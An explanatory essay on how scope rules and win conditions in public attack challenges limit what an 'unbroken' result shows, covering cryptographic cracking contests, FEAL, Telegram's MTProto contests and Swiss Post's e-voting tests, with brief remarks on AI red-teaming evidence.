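# What "Unbroken" Means: Scope Rules in Public Attack Challenges and the Security Claims They Support

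## What a public attack challenge is and what "unbroken" reports

A public attack challenge is an open or semi-open invitation to attack a system under published rules, usually for a prize. Companies have issued them for ciphers, firewalls and web servers, and governments have issued them for online voting systems. AI laboratories now issue them for model safeguards, which are measures that stop a model from giving harmful help, such as refusal training or filters. If an attacker succeeds, the sponsor pays and learns of a flaw. If nobody succeeds, the sponsor often announces that the system is "unbroken".

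How strong a security claim "unbroken" supports depends on the challenge's rules and on who took part. The scope of a challenge is the set of targets, kinds of access and methods that the rules allow. Its win condition is the rules' definition of a successful attack. Either can differ from the threat model, which describes who the real adversary is, what they can reach and what they want. The participant pool is the people, and now AI systems, who attacked the target, often a much smaller group than those invited. A null result, which sponsors call "unbroken", means that nobody reported an attack meeting the win condition.

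In 2013, a cloud company offered $25,000 to anyone who could break in, and its press release announced that 700 hackers from 49 countries had taken up the challenge. Errata Security's *Snakeoil vs. bounties* (2013) objected that the target was a separate network set up only for the contest. The service that customers used was out of scope, so a failure to break in would have been evidence only about the contest network. The count of 700 sign-ups also doesn't show how long participants spent trying.

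The stakes are higher when someone wants to use the result in a safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting. Anyone who cites a survived challenge as evidence in a safety case for an AI model has to state exactly what surviving it shows.

### The main forms

In a prize contest with a fixed goal, the sponsor sets one task, such as recovering a secret key, and pays the first person to complete it before a deadline. Most "unbroken" announcements come from these contests, because the task is either completed or not.

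A bug bounty is a programme that pays for reported flaws within a stated scope. It has no single goal and usually no closing date, and a bounty for a large product normally pays out regularly. Errata Security treats those payments as the mark of an honest company and argues that Google's Chrome browser earned its reputation by paying out so often. The post's claim that a bounty exposes everything to attack is too strong, since bounties have scopes too, but it is right that a sponsor who pays for many kinds of flaw has less control over the outcome.

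Design competitions work differently. In 1998 the US standards agency NIST accepted 15 candidate ciphers for its Advanced Encryption Standard (AES) and asked cryptographers everywhere to analyse them, with no key to recover. *Status Report on the First Round* (Nechvatal, Barker and colleagues, 1999) records 28 submitted papers and 56 sets of public comments. Many of the attacks it lists were impractical. One, on LOKI97, needed about 2^56 plaintexts with their encryptions. Another worked only on a version of CRYPTON cut down to six rounds (a round is one pass of the scrambling step that a cipher repeats). NIST considered all of this when it chose five finalists, and said that the choice did not endorse their security. The report also says that NIST had received no comments on security analysis for some candidates, which matters when interpreting the absence of a reported attack.

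A red team is a group of people who attack a system at its owner's request to find its weaknesses. In a public red-team event, the organiser opens that job to outsiders. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025), a paper on public red-teaming of AI, says the main aim is coverage, a view of all the ways a system can do harm. Success therefore means collecting a wide range of failures rather than one winning entry. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns against concluding much when a red team finds few failures, because red teams often miss bugs, especially when they have little access or few resources. Results also vary with the team's make-up, its instructions, the number of attack rounds and the tools the model can use.

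### Schneier's case against cracking contests

The best-known criticism of public attack challenges is *The Fallacy of Cracking Contests* (Schneier, 1998), an essay by the cryptographer Bruce Schneier, who then ran the consultancy Counterpane Systems. He gives three reasons why an unclaimed prize does not show that a product is secure.

Schneier begins with the contest rules, which he calls arbitrary. Cryptanalysts normally assume that an attacker knows everything about a system except the secret key. They also accept any result, from a practical break to a theoretical sign that the cipher is weaker than its designers said. Contests usually give attackers less information and accept fewer kinds of result. Schneier's example is Jaws Technologies, a company that published an encrypted file and offered a prize for the original text, but kept its algorithm secret. Academic cryptanalysts mostly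 lack the skill or patience to reverse-engineer a hidden algorithm, so they ignore such offers. Several widely deployed ciphers, including the one that protected DVDs, went unbroken for years while their algorithms were secret, then were broken within months of disclosure.

His next complaint is that nobody controls the analysis. Ten people who each work 100 hours produce 1,000 hours of analysis only if they try different things. If all ten run the same obvious attacks, the sponsor gets about 100 hours of analysis, repeated nine times. The sponsor seldom knows which happened, because losing entrants have no reason to report what they tried. Gene Spafford, a computer scientist at Purdue University, had made the same point two years earlier in the newsletter Cipher (1996). In his example, someone tests a calculator 10,000 times, but 9,000 of the tests are additions with zero, so most of the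 calculator is still untested despite the impressive total.

Prize money also limits how much analysis a challenge can attract. Schneier prices a competent cryptanalyst at a conservative $125 an hour. At that rate, a $10,000 prize pays for two weeks of work, which he considers too short even to go through the code. A $100,000 prize pays for about 20 weeks, which might be worth a look, but he doubts that it covers a thorough job. A $1 million prize pays for roughly four years and starts to be interesting, but most companies cannot afford it. These figures all assume that the analyst wins. Someone who rates the chance of winning at one in ten should value the $100,000 prize at $10,000, which pays for only two weeks. A skilled analyst does better to take paid work or study a system whose flaws will make a publishable paper.

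The lack of a reported break would be informative if capable people with realistic access had searched widely and would have reported what they found. Each complaint undermines one of these conditions. Spafford's piece in Cipher addresses whether a break would be reported. Someone who finds a way in may save it for a more profitable time, or stay quiet for fear of legal trouble. The vendor may fail to notice a break-in, or decide that it didn't meet the narrow definition of success.

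Schneier made an exception for the RSA challenges, public problems in factoring and key search, which he thought fair and useful because researchers already cared about those problems. He also defended his own contest for Twofish, a cipher he and his colleagues had entered in the AES competition. His *Announcement* (1998) offered $8,000 for the best published cryptanalysis of Twofish by anyone outside the team and $2,000 for the runner-up. The contest set no message to decrypt, and any significant new result could win, even one far short of a break.

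Fauzan Mirza and Sean Murphy won the prize, according to *$10,000 Twofish Cryptanalysis Contest*, for a paper on the key schedule, the part of a cipher that derives working keys from the secret one. The designers' own page, *Twofish and AES News*, describes their finding as an interesting property. Under the usual rules, the paper would have won nothing, Twofish would have been reported as unbroken, and no one would have learned about this property of its key schedule. The contest still had a weakness, because the designers were the judges and their decision was final. Schneier himself lists distrust of sponsors' judging among the reasons experts stay away from contests.

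### A flawed cipher that nobody broke under the rules

Schneier's strongest evidence is FEAL, a cipher from the Japanese telephone company NTT. Its designers ran a contest that nobody won, and cryptographers later broke the cipher repeatedly. Schneier misremembered the contest as taking place in the mid-1980s and supplying only an encrypted file. Under NTT's rules, published in *The FEAL-8 Cryptosystem and a Call for Attack* (Miyaguchi, 1990), it ran from August 1989 to August 1991. The algorithm was public, and entrants had to find the key from 8,192 bytes of plaintext and the matching ciphertext. This was one of the fairer contests by the standards of Schneier's essay, yet it did not reveal the cipher's weakness.

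The reason is the amount and kind of data the rules supplied. FEAL encrypts 8-byte blocks, so 8,192 bytes make 1,024 pairs of plaintext and ciphertext. *Celebrating the 25th year of FEAL* (Matsui, 2012) lists the published attacks on the eight-round version and the data each one needs. A known plaintext is one the attacker merely sees, while a chosen plaintext is one the attacker picks and has the system encrypt.

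| Attack on eight-round FEAL | Data needed |
|---|---|
| Tardy-Corfdir and Gilbert, 1990 | 10,000 chosen plaintexts |
| Biham and Shamir, 1991 | 2,000 chosen plaintexts |
| Matsui and Yamagishi, 1992 | 2^15 to 2^28 known plaintexts |
| Biham, 1994 | 2^24 known plaintexts |
| *Supplied by NTT's contest* | *1,024 known plaintexts in the opening stage* |

Every attack in the list requires more than the contestants were given. The earliest dates from 1990, so the cipher was already broken in the cryptographers' sense while the prize was still on offer.

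NTT also knew about one attack before it wrote the rules. In March 1989 the cryptographer Adi Shamir had demonstrated a method against FEAL-8 that, as Miyaguchi understood it, relied on chosen plaintexts. It also needed the simplest mode of operation, in which the cipher encrypts each block separately under the same key. Miyaguchi argued that the method posed no practical threat because users could easily avoid these conditions.

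The contest's final stage followed the same reasoning. A finalist could either work with plaintexts that NTT had chosen, encrypted in the simple mode, or supply 8,192 bytes of plaintext for NTT to encrypt in a mode that first mixes each block with the previous ciphertext. This mixing takes away the attacker's control over what enters the cipher. Finalists could not choose plaintexts for the simple mode. Orwant (1989) observed, in a message written a month after the contest opened, that the rules seemed designed to exclude Shamir's method.

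This is a scope exclusion, a rule that bars, or refuses to reward, an attack that a real adversary could use. NTT's argument for it may have held for careful users, but it was about how people would deploy the cipher, and the contest did not test it. The prize was also small. One million yen was then worth a few thousand dollars by Orwant's estimate, less than two weeks' pay at Schneier's rate, and entrants covered their own costs.

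In 2012, Matsui described the old problem as still "unsolved (or forgotten)", and nobody can tell which from the null result. He then offered $1,500 to whoever could recover the key of a longer-key version of FEAL-8 from the fewest known plaintexts, up to a limit of 2^20. Within a year, a team recovered it from 2^14 in about 14 hours of computing. Because the new challenge had a graded win condition, it produced a measurement of the cipher's weakness, which the old pass-or-fail challenge had not.

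### What a null result can support

A working attack proves that a weakness exists, however odd the contest, but an unbroken challenge does not prove that a system is secure. *Unfalsifiability of security claims* (Herley, 2016) argues that no observation could justify declaring an arbitrary system secure. Some sponsors have acknowledged this. Jon Wiederspan, whose company ComVista ran a $10,000 challenge for Macintosh web servers, replied to Spafford in Cipher that the challenge was never meant as proof of security. He wrote that ComVista had finished its testing beforehand, or it would not have risked the money.

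A null result on its own shows only that these participants, with this access and in this period, reported no attack that met this win condition. A conclusion about the system also requires assumptions about the participants' skill and effort, their willingness to report, and the match between the scope and the threat model. For FEAL, the result does not support such a conclusion, whatever one assumes about the participants, because the scope did not match the threat model.

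Schneier ends his essay with a stronger claim, that contests like these prove nothing. This is in tension with his own alternative, the years of expert analysis that he says make people trust established ciphers. That analysis also produced a null result, because many people looked and did not find a practical break. So his real complaint is that contests leave the amount and quality of the search unknown. Lie and Satyanarayanan read him in roughly this way in their 2007 paper *Quantifying the Strength of Security Systems*, which proposed challenges under an independent organiser.

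Even a serious public search for attacks leaves a good deal of risk. *Quantifying risks in cryptographic selection processes* (Bernstein, 2023) tracks the 69 submissions to NIST's competition for ciphers that can withstand quantum computers. At the end of the first round, 48 were publicly unbroken. By November 2023, cryptanalysts had broken 12 of those 48, or a quarter. "Broken" here means easier to attack than the competition's minimum standard allowed. Bernstein cautions that the true share of breakable designs could be much higher.

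Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how far one test result should change a person's belief about an AI model, and argues that finding no failures can be strong evidence of safety. If the harmful behaviour would show up often in an unsafe model, a clean result on a benchmark of modest size is stronger evidence of safety than a single reproduced failure is of danger. Rarer harms need larger benchmarks, with about ten times as many trials for harms that are ten times rarer, and below a certain rate no benchmark of feasible size can give the required assurance. Kaur checked eight evaluation suites and found them adequate for frequent harms but several orders of magnitude too small for rare, catastrophic ones. The calculation assumes that the trials are roughly independent, a condition that Schneier's ten people and their 1,000 hours do not meet.

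Concluding that a survived challenge proves nothing is therefore as careless as concluding that the target is secure. For any challenge, it is useful to ask which claim the null result supports and under what conditions.

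## Telegram's encryption contests, 2013 to 2015

Telegram is a messaging app that the brothers Pavel and Nikolai Durov launched in 2013 with an encryption protocol of their own design, MTProto. Its ordinary "cloud" chats are encrypted between each phone and Telegram's servers, where Telegram can read them. Its "secret chats" use end-to-end encryption, so only the two phones should hold the key, but users have to switch them on. Many cryptographers distrusted the design, and Telegram responded with two prize contests, which nobody won. The second gave contestants far more power than the first, so its lack of a winner is stronger evidence of security, though weaker than Telegram suggested.

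### The first contest

From December 2013, an account called Paul sent an account called Nick a daily message containing a secret email address. To win $200,000 in bitcoin, a contestant had to write to that address before 1 March 2014, quote the whole message and explain the attack. Tech.eu's *Cracking contest* (2013) reproduces the contest announcement.

According to Telegram's *Security Contest Winter 2013-2014 FAQ*, contestants had a description of the protocol, the app's source code, and a log of all Paul's traffic since he signed up, updated in real time. They could message Paul themselves and watch the encrypted result arrive. They could also send altered packets to Telegram's server, for instance to replay old ones.

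Contestants could not control the server or alter what it sent to Paul and Nick, and they had no access to either phone. The server's code was secret. Telegram said it would provide tools for "more complicated active attacks" only if nobody had won by March.

Telegram framed the contest as a test of whether an internet provider, or anyone else intercepting traffic, could decrypt conversations. If nobody won, Telegram expected only "indirect evidence" that this was hard. The claim was modest, but the rules did not quite match it, because an internet provider can change traffic in both directions as well as record it.

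The rules also did not cover the main complaint about Telegram. Two days before Tech.eu's report, the security developer Geoffroy Couprie had published *Telegram, AKA "Stand back, we have Math PhDs!"* (2013), which summed up the app's threat model as "trust the server". He argued that whoever ran the server could carry out a man-in-the-middle attack on two users without their noticing. Telegram disputed the review, and Couprie corrected a claim about reused keys. Contestants could not test his argument about the server, because the rules assumed the server was honest.

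### The flaw that could not win

Within days, a user of the Russian site Habr who went by x7mz found a flaw of exactly this kind in secret chats.

Secret chats set up their key by Diffie-Hellman exchange, a standard method for agreeing on a secret over a line that others can read. Two numbers, p and g, are public. Alice picks a secret number a and sends g^a mod p, the remainder when g^a is divided by p. Bob picks a secret number b and sends g^b mod p. Each then raises the value they received to the power of their own secret number, mod p, which gives both of them the same key, g^(ab) mod p. An eavesdropper who sees only the two transmitted values has no practical way to compute the key.

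An attacker who can replace the messages has an easier job. The server picks its own secret t and sends g^t mod p to both users in place of the values they sent each other. Alice then computes the key g^(at) mod p, and Bob computes g^(bt) mod p. The server can compute both keys, so it can decrypt and read each message, then encrypt it again for the other user. Users can detect this by comparing fingerprints, short summaries of their keys that Telegram displays as pictures. Alice and Bob see different pictures because their keys differ.

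Telegram's original protocol had one more step. Each phone combined its Diffie-Hellman result with a nonce, a supposedly random number sent by the server, using XOR. This operation compares two binary numbers digit by digit and writes 1 where they differ. XORing with the same number twice cancels out, and the attack depends on that:

1. The server sends Bob any nonce, n_B. Bob's key is g^(bt) XOR n_B.
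2. The server sends Alice the nonce n_A = g^(at) XOR g^(bt) XOR n_B.
3. Alice computes g^(at) XOR n_A. The two copies of g^(at) cancel, which leaves g^(bt) XOR n_B, the same key as Bob's.

As an example with small numbers, let p = 23, g = 5 and t = 3, so the server passes on 5^3 mod 23 = 10.

| | Alice | Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Secret number | 6 | 15 |
| Value sent to the server | 8 | 19 |
| Value received from the server | 10 | 10 |
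| Diffie-Hellman result | 10^6 mod 23 = 6 | 10^15 mod 23 = 5 |
| Nonce from the server | 18 | 17 |
| Final key | 6 XOR 18 = 20 | 5 XOR 17 = 20 |

The server gets the 6 and the 5 by cubing the values Alice and Bob sent, and chooses 18 to make the keys agree. The fingerprints match, so a user who compares them sees nothing wrong. Jakobsen (2015) points out in *A practical cryptanalysis of the Telegram messaging protocol* that the attack works only if the users send their values before the server reveals the nonce, which was the order the protocol used.

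Telegram conceded the flaw on 21 December 2013 in *Crowdsourcing a More Secure Future*. It said that the nonce was there to protect phones with weak random number generators, and that the threat had stayed theoretical because Telegram had always controlled the server. The cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda rejects the first explanation in *The Most Backdoor-Looking Bug I’ve Ever Seen*. He argues that a number chosen by the server protects against everyone except the server, which is the adversary that end-to-end encryption exists to keep out. Telegram's second defence requires users to trust the company, which secret chats are supposed to make unnecessary. Nobody outside Telegram can say whether the nonce was a blunder or a deliberate back door.

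According to Telegram, the finding would not have helped x7mz decipher Paul's traffic and win. The company paid him $100,000 anyway and opened a bounty, starting at $500, for any report that led to a change in code or configuration. This was generous, and it also made the exercise more useful. Under the contest rules alone, Telegram would have announced in March that nobody had won, a result equally likely with or without the flaw. The first contest therefore provided no evidence about security against a dishonest server.

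### Marlinspike's counter-challenge

Moxie Marlinspike, who developed the rival encrypted messenger TextSecure (later Signal), was among the critics. He wrote on Hacker News, as moxie, that Telegram needed to justify its "extremely unusual protocol choices" publicly. In December 2013 he also challenged Telegram's developers to break a deliberately terrible protocol on terms similar to those of their own contest.

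In his protocol, Alice asks Bob for a public key and Bob sends an 896-bit RSA key, which nobody signs or checks. Alice uses it to encrypt a random secret, without the random padding that good practice requires. Both sides hash the secret with MD2, an obsolete hash function, to get a 128-bit message key. Alice then XORs her message with that key. The random numbers come from Dual_EC_DRBG, a generator widely suspected of containing a back door for the US National Security Agency.

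Anyone who can alter the traffic can break this protocol immediately by replacing Bob's key with their own. Someone who has only a recording of the traffic can't do that, and several of the other flaws give them little help. The missing padding matters little when the secret is random and Alice sends it once. MD2's known weaknesses don't make its output easy to guess, and the published attacks on Dual_EC_DRBG require seeing some of the generator's output, which this protocol may never reveal. An attacker could try to factor the RSA key, but the largest RSA key publicly factored at the time was 768 bits.

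The example does have a flaw. A 128-bit key covers only 16 characters, so a longer message has to reuse it, and anyone who guesses 16 consecutive characters can recover the key and read the rest. Telegram's own sample message began "Hey Nick, so here is the secret email address", and guessing that opening would be more than enough. A contestant with only the log might therefore have broken Marlinspike's protocol on messages like Paul's. Marlinspike could have fixed this flaw by stretching the key to the length of the message, but the fatal flaw would have remained.

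With that fix his reasoning holds, because a protocol that is useless in practice could survive the contest. The example doesn't show how often bad protocols would survive, and it doesn't refute the narrower claim about passive eavesdroppers. But after x7mz's discovery the same month, the argument no longer depended on an invented example.

### The second contest

On 4 November 2014, Telegram (2014) announced a new contest with a $300,000 prize. Contestants now played an attacker who fully controlled the servers and the lines between them, and had three months to extract a secret email address from a secret chat between Paul and Nick.

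Contestants worked through a bot that passed them every message and waited for them to decide what to deliver. They could replace the values in the key exchange, replay or alter messages, run any number of chats in parallel, and have either side encrypt text that they chose. Telegram guaranteed that the address would appear in at least one of the first ten messages of a session, and that everything else would be dictionary words and punctuation. It also promised to release the keys afterwards so that anyone could check that the messages had contained the address.

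This answered the critics. Had the nonce still been in the protocol, x7mz's attack would have won. Telegram's *Crypto Contest Ends* (2015) reported on 11 February that nobody had succeeded. The result was evidence about security against the right kind of attacker, but the announcement did not say how many people had tried or for how long.

The rules still favoured the defender in several ways. Paul and Nick were programs that performed every check in Telegram's security guidelines. They compared fingerprints over an independent channel at the start of each chat and abandoned the chat if any check failed. Most people are less careful. Valsorda thinks that even if only 1% of users compare fingerprints, someone would probably notice mass interception, but this does little to protect an individual target who never compares them.

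The fixed procedure also ruled out a known shortcut. The fingerprint was 128 bits long, so matching an existing one would take an attacker in the middle about 2^128 attempts. Juliano Rizzo and Alexander Jung-Loddenkemper, whose attack Jakobsen describes, found that about 2^65 would be enough if the attacker could trick both users into starting a secret chat at the same moment, because the attacker could then vary both keys until two fingerprints matched. In the contest, one side always opened the chat and the other replied, and each step had to finish within an hour. Jakobsen estimated that the 2^65 search would take months on a $370 hashing machine, or seconds on the whole Bitcoin network, not counting the Diffie-Hellman arithmetic. Telegram later lengthened the fingerprint to 288 bits, but maintained in *Hash Collisions for Diffie-Hellman Keys* that the attack had been infeasible.

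Older versions of the app were out of scope too. The bot used only the current message format, which numbers messages so that the server can't repeat or reorder them unnoticed. Telegram still supported earlier formats without this protection. Jakobsen simulated a chat in which one user had an old client and found that a malicious server could replay, withhold and reorder messages, and send a user's own messages back to them.

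Telegram offered a separate $100,000 for getting the bot to accept a forged message, but only if the message decrypted to a text that the bot had never encrypted in that session. In September 2015, seven months after the contest ended, Jakobsen demonstrated forgeries that this condition would have excluded. MTProto adds random padding to the end of each message, and Telegram's Android app did not check it properly. Jakobsen added between 1 and 20 blocks of junk to encrypted messages, and decryption code taken from the app accepted every one. A second attack replaced the last block and had about a one in 4.3 billion chance of succeeding per attempt. One run succeeded after 5.8 hours.

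In both attacks the recipient sees the original message, so on a natural reading of the rules neither would have earned the bonus. Both show that Telegram's encryption lacked security against chosen-ciphertext attack, a standard requirement for modern encryption. A scheme meets this requirement if an attacker learns nothing about a message even when they can have any *other* ciphertext decrypted. With Jakobsen's method, the attacker submits a padded copy of the ciphertext for decryption and gets the original message back. He and his supervisor, Claudio Orlandi, saw no way to use this to read real users' chats.

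### What later analysts found

Telegram introduced a revised protocol, MTProto 2.0, in 2017, so the contest results apply to a design it has since replaced. *Automated Symbolic Verification of Telegram's MTProto 2.0* (2020) analysed the new version with ProVerif, a program that searches for attacks by an adversary who controls the network. This kind of analysis treats the encryption as perfect and looks for faults in how the protocol uses it. The paper left analysis of the encryption scheme to future work.

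Martin Albrecht and colleagues at Royal Holloway and ETH Zurich took that up in 2021, and found four attacks on the layer between phone and server. They also proved that a slightly modified version of the protocol keeps messages confidential and intact, but the proof rests on assumptions about its components that nobody had studied before. Telegram's *MTProto Analysis* responds to each attack:

- An attacker on the network could change the order of a user's messages, so that a "yes" about pizza became a "yes" about crime. Telegram saw no need to redesign the protocol for this, since the attacker can't read the messages, but it tightened the handling of requests that depend on order.
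- Messages that the app sent a second time violated a formal definition of secrecy. Telegram disputed this and changed how the app resends them.
- The time that apps took to process an altered message could leak part of its text. The attacker would first have to know two random 64-bit values, which Telegram considered impossible in practice. It updated the apps in June 2021.
- Tiny differences in the server's response time could expose the initial key exchange, given about 2^32 requests. Telegram said that ordinary delays inside its servers hid these differences, and it added further protection in July.

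None of the four results would have revealed Paul's email address on its own. The second contest had also removed the phone-to-server layer, which was reasonable because its attacker already controlled the server. Outside a contest, such partial results counted, and so did proofs, which could not have been contest entries.

Their work doesn't show that the contests' results were wrong. Valsorda, a critic of the design, describes a consensus that the current version has no known break serious enough to affect users. The larger gap is that the contests didn't test whether an observer could track users. In May 2026, the security researcher Lukasz Olejnik warned in *Telegram can expose long-lived user identifiers at the network layer* that Telegram sends a long-lived identifier, the auth_key_id, over connections without an outer layer of encryption, and that an observer can use it to track people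 without decrypting any messages. The internet provider in Telegram's 2013 question could do this. The logs of Paul's traffic probably contained the same kind of identifier, visible to every contestant, but the prize was only for reading his messages.

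## Public hacking tests of Swiss Post's online voting system, 2019 to 2026

Telegram wrote the rules for its own contests, but the Swiss federal government and the cantons set the requirements for a public hacking test of a new online voting system at Swiss Post, the national postal company. The Spanish company Scytl had built the system, and federal law required Swiss Post to publish the source code. In early 2019, hackers attacked the system while researchers read its code. None of the hackers broke in, but the researchers found three critical errors, one of which would have let insiders change votes without leaving a trace.

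### The 2019 test

The test ran for four weeks, from 25 February to 24 March, on a system built exactly as the live one would be. The organisers switched off one defence, a tool that blocks suspicious internet addresses, so that it would not hinder participants. SCRT, a security company working for the government and cantons, assessed the reports. Swiss Post offered between 100 and 50,000 francs for each useful report.

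Swiss Post's *Ballot box not hacked, errors in the source code* (2019) announced that around 3,200 IT experts had attacked the system. The final report on the test, the Swiss Federal Chancellery's *Vote électronique* (2019), shows how few of them are known to have done much:

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Registered | 3,186 |
| Logged in to the test platform | 1,090 people or teams |
| Obtained voting cards for the test | 822 |
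| Submitted at least one report | 80 |

Those 80 people sent in 173 reports. SCRT confirmed 16, all departures from best practice, which is the lowest severity class. Swiss Post paid 2,000 francs in total. Nobody entered the infrastructure, manipulated a vote or broke the secrecy of the ballot. Most people who took a voting card reported nothing. The Chancellery, the federal office that oversees national votes, assumed that interested citizens as well as experts had taken part.

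Swiss Post had published the source code on 7 February. By the end of the test, reviewers had sent in 84 reports on it. Swiss Post accepted 28 of these and rated three as critical. One of the three also affected an older version of the system, which four cantons had used since 2016. Swiss Post withdrew the system from the national vote of 19 May, and no version of it ran in the federal elections that October.

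### Why both results hold

The intrusion test checked whether outsiders could break into the system. The three critical errors concerned verifiability, which is meant to expose cheating by someone already inside the system or in control of a voter's computer.

The system offered two kinds of verifiability, individual and universal. Individual verifiability relies on a paper sheet, mailed to each voter, with a secret code for every possible answer. After the voter chooses, the website must display the matching code, so the voter should see a wrong code if a computer secretly changes the vote. Universal verifiability covers the count. Each server that handles the encrypted votes must produce a mathematical proof that it handled them correctly, and auditors check the proofs. Haines, Lewis and colleagues explain in *How not to prove your election outcome* that the result should be trustworthy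 as long as at least one server is honest.

The first error was in the shuffle. Several servers mix the encrypted votes in turn before decryption, so that nobody can trace a vote to a voter, and each server must prove that the votes coming out are the ones that went in. The proof is sound only if nobody knows a certain relation between some of the numbers it uses, but the system gave no evidence of how those numbers were generated. A server that knew the relation could replace votes and still produce a proof that passed verification.

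Swiss Post replied in *Error in the source code discovered and rectified* that an attacker would need control of its secured infrastructure and help from several insiders. That is true, but universal verifiability is meant to detect exactly such an attacker. Telegram's defence of its nonce had the same weakness. Swiss Post also disclosed that the error had been known since 2017 and that Scytl had never fully corrected it.

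The next flaw came from a number missing from a calculation. A first paper also called *How not to prove your election outcome* (Lewis, Pereira and Teague, 2019) described it in the proofs of correct decryption. The same mistake affected the proofs that voters' devices send with each ballot, where it is easier to follow.

In simplified form, the device sends an encrypted vote E and a second number F, which ties the vote to the codes the voter will see. It must prove that F = E^k, where k is a secret belonging to that voter's card. A matching public number, K = g^k, is already known to the servers. All the arithmetic uses remainders after division by a large prime. The proof has three steps:

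1. The device picks a random number a and computes B₁ = g^a and B₂ = E^a.
2. It receives a challenge, c.
3. It answers with z = a + ck. The server accepts if g^z = B₁ × K^c and E^z = B₂ × F^c.

If F is false, at most one value of the challenge c will let the device pass, and the device has to fix all its other numbers before it learns c. In a live exchange, the server would choose c at random. To avoid this exchange, the system used the Fiat-Shamir transform, a standard method in which the device computes c itself by hashing its numbers. The device can't steer the result because a hash function's output is unpredictable. But this is safe only if every number in the claim goes into the hash, and the system left out E. A dishonest device could therefore choose F, B₁ and B₂, compute c and z, and then work out an E that passes the check.

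A toy example with the prime 23 shows the trick. Let g = 2 and k = 3, so K = 8. The voter's real choice is 3, and 3^3 leaves a remainder of 4, so F should be 4. The dishonest device sends F = 4, picks a = 5, which gives B₁ = 9, and makes up B₂ = 2. Suppose the hash of these numbers is 4. Then z = 5 + 4 × 3 = 17, and the device needs an E for which E^17 equals 2 × 4^4, which leaves 6. The number 13 works:

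| Check | Left side | Right side |
|---|---|---|
| g^z = B₁ × K^c | 2^17 leaves 18 | 9 × 8^4 leaves 18 |
| E^z = B₂ × F^c | 13^17 leaves 6 | 2 × 4^4 leaves 6 |
| *The claim itself:* F = E^k | *4* | *13^3 leaves 12* |

Both checks pass although the claim is false. The voter sees the right codes and believes the vote has arrived, but the system has received nonsense that no one can count. As Swiss Post pointed out, officials would notice such invalid votes when they decrypted the ballot box, but the proofs would still pass. In the decryption proofs, the same omission let a dishonest server turn a valid vote into nonsense and produce a proof that Lewis and colleagues said would "verify perfectly". Including the missing numbers in the hash fixes the flaw.

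A contestant with a web browser and a test voting card could not act as a dishonest server, so the test could not expose the errors in the count. The ballot flaw, however, needed only a dishonest voting device, which any contestant could have built. The rules promised payment for a device that cast "yes" and displayed "no" without the voter noticing. Nobody demonstrated the flaw during the test, so in this case the null result may reflect a lack of skilled effort as well as limited scope.

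### Reviewers outside the rules

Anyone who wanted official access to the code had to agree not to publish a flaw until 45 days after the last communication with the owners about it, so each new exchange of messages would restart the waiting period. Lewis, Pereira and Teague never accepted these terms. According to Open Privacy's *Reseach into Cryptographic Vulnerabilities impacting the Swiss Post / Scytl e-voting System*, they worked from a leaked copy so that nobody could stop them from speaking publicly. They still coordinated publication with Swiss Post and the Chancellery.

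Critics argued that the terms broke federal law, which entitles anyone to examine the code and publish studies of it. The Chancellery told Swiss Post to revise the terms. Swiss Post paid the researchers a bounty anyway. Open Privacy, the research organisation where Lewis worked, received 2,500 francs, more than all the participants in the intrusion test combined.

The three errors officially fell outside the test because nobody had demonstrated them by attacking the system. The Swiss Federal Chancellery nevertheless called the reports about them the most valuable of all and recommended looking at incentives for such work. It also suspected that publicity about the test had drawn more people to the code, in which case the test helped to find flaws outside its scope.

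### The exclusions and the Chancellery's defence

The test covered only Swiss Post's voting infrastructure. Participants could not attack the cantons, the printing companies or Swiss Post's other services. The rules also banned denial-of-service attacks, which overload a system until voters can't reach it. Social engineering, which means using fake messages to trick people into breaking procedure, earned no reward. Neither did attacks on voters' devices, except in the yes-and-no case.

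The Swiss Federal Chancellery answered criticism of the test's scope at a press briefing on the first day. Its *Public intrusion test Swiss Post system 2019* explains why some attacks were excluded. Attacks on the cantons and printers were out of scope because neither group was taking part. Denial-of-service attacks would teach nothing new, could be tested elsewhere and would disrupt other participants' work. Social engineering exploits people's mistakes, which a mock election can't realistically reproduce. The Chancellery conceded that some forbidden attacks were linked to relevant risks, but argued that there were more effective ways to control those risks. It said the test was meant to find weaknesses and make more independent experts familiar with the system, not to prove that e-voting could not be hacked.

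Most of this reasoning is persuasive. Swiss Post can measure how much traffic its servers withstand without inviting thousands of strangers to flood them. A volunteer who clicks on a fake message in a mock election has no real vote to lose, so the click is weak evidence of how voters behave. Swiss Post also could hardly promise immunity from prosecution for attacks on organisations that had not agreed to take part. A good test can leave some attacks out, as long as they are covered in another way.

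The defence therefore depends on those other measures. The Chancellery named verifiability as a "particularly effective" one, along with regular audits and certification. Within weeks, researchers showed that the verifiability was broken in software that had been going through certification. But publishing the code, another of the measures, exposed the flaws before the new version had handled a real vote. The older version, with the flaw in its ballots, had been in use for three years.

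The system's security depends on the printing office being honest, because the office sees every code on every voter's sheet. If a dishonest printer worked with whoever controlled the voters' devices, voters could see the right codes even if the system recorded different votes from the ones they intended. Neither the intrusion test nor a review of the proofs addresses this risk, so someone has to check how the printing office operates.

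### Tests and expert reviews since 2019

Cantons resumed online voting in 2023 with a revised system. The Swiss Federal Chancellery now commissions separate expert examinations of the system's cryptographic protocol, software, operations and resistance to intrusion, according to the Chancellery's *Examination of systems*. The law also requires a permanent bug bounty.

That bounty has a much wider scope than the 2019 test. Under its March 2026 rules, Swiss Post pays for flaws in the code, specification and protocol, and offers up to €230,000 for a way to manipulate votes without voters or the system detecting it. Attacks may rely on dishonest servers, as long as at least one of the four control components, the servers that check one another, stays honest. An error like the one in the 2019 shuffle could now earn a large reward. The rules still exclude denial of service, social engineering,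 physical attacks and infiltration of the print office.

The annual intrusion tests continued, and expert reviewers kept finding problems that the testers did not. According to Swiss Post's *Publications and source code*, about 3,400 people took part over four weeks in 2022, and none got into the infrastructure. *Running the Race* (Haines, Pereira and Teague, 2022) reported that the software checked whether a message carried a valid signature but not whose signature it was, so a dishonest component with a valid key of its own could pass itself off as the honest one. The reviewers thought that the auditors' software could catch this, but Swiss Post had not yet published the relevant parts when they first reported the flaw. They also praised the process for finding such problems before the revised system went into use.

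The two methods' results came closest together in time in 2024. That year's public test ended on 3 July with one confirmed finding, which Swiss Post's *The key facts about the 2024 e-voting hacker test* describes as an improvement in communication between servers with no bearing on security. Eight days later, Haines (2024), in *Final Report on Releases 1.4.0 to 1.4.3*, told the Chancellery that he was still finding new problems, one of them several years old, that violated the system's privacy and integrity goals within its threat model. The intrusion test examined the servers' defences, so its result should not have been read as evidence about the protocol.

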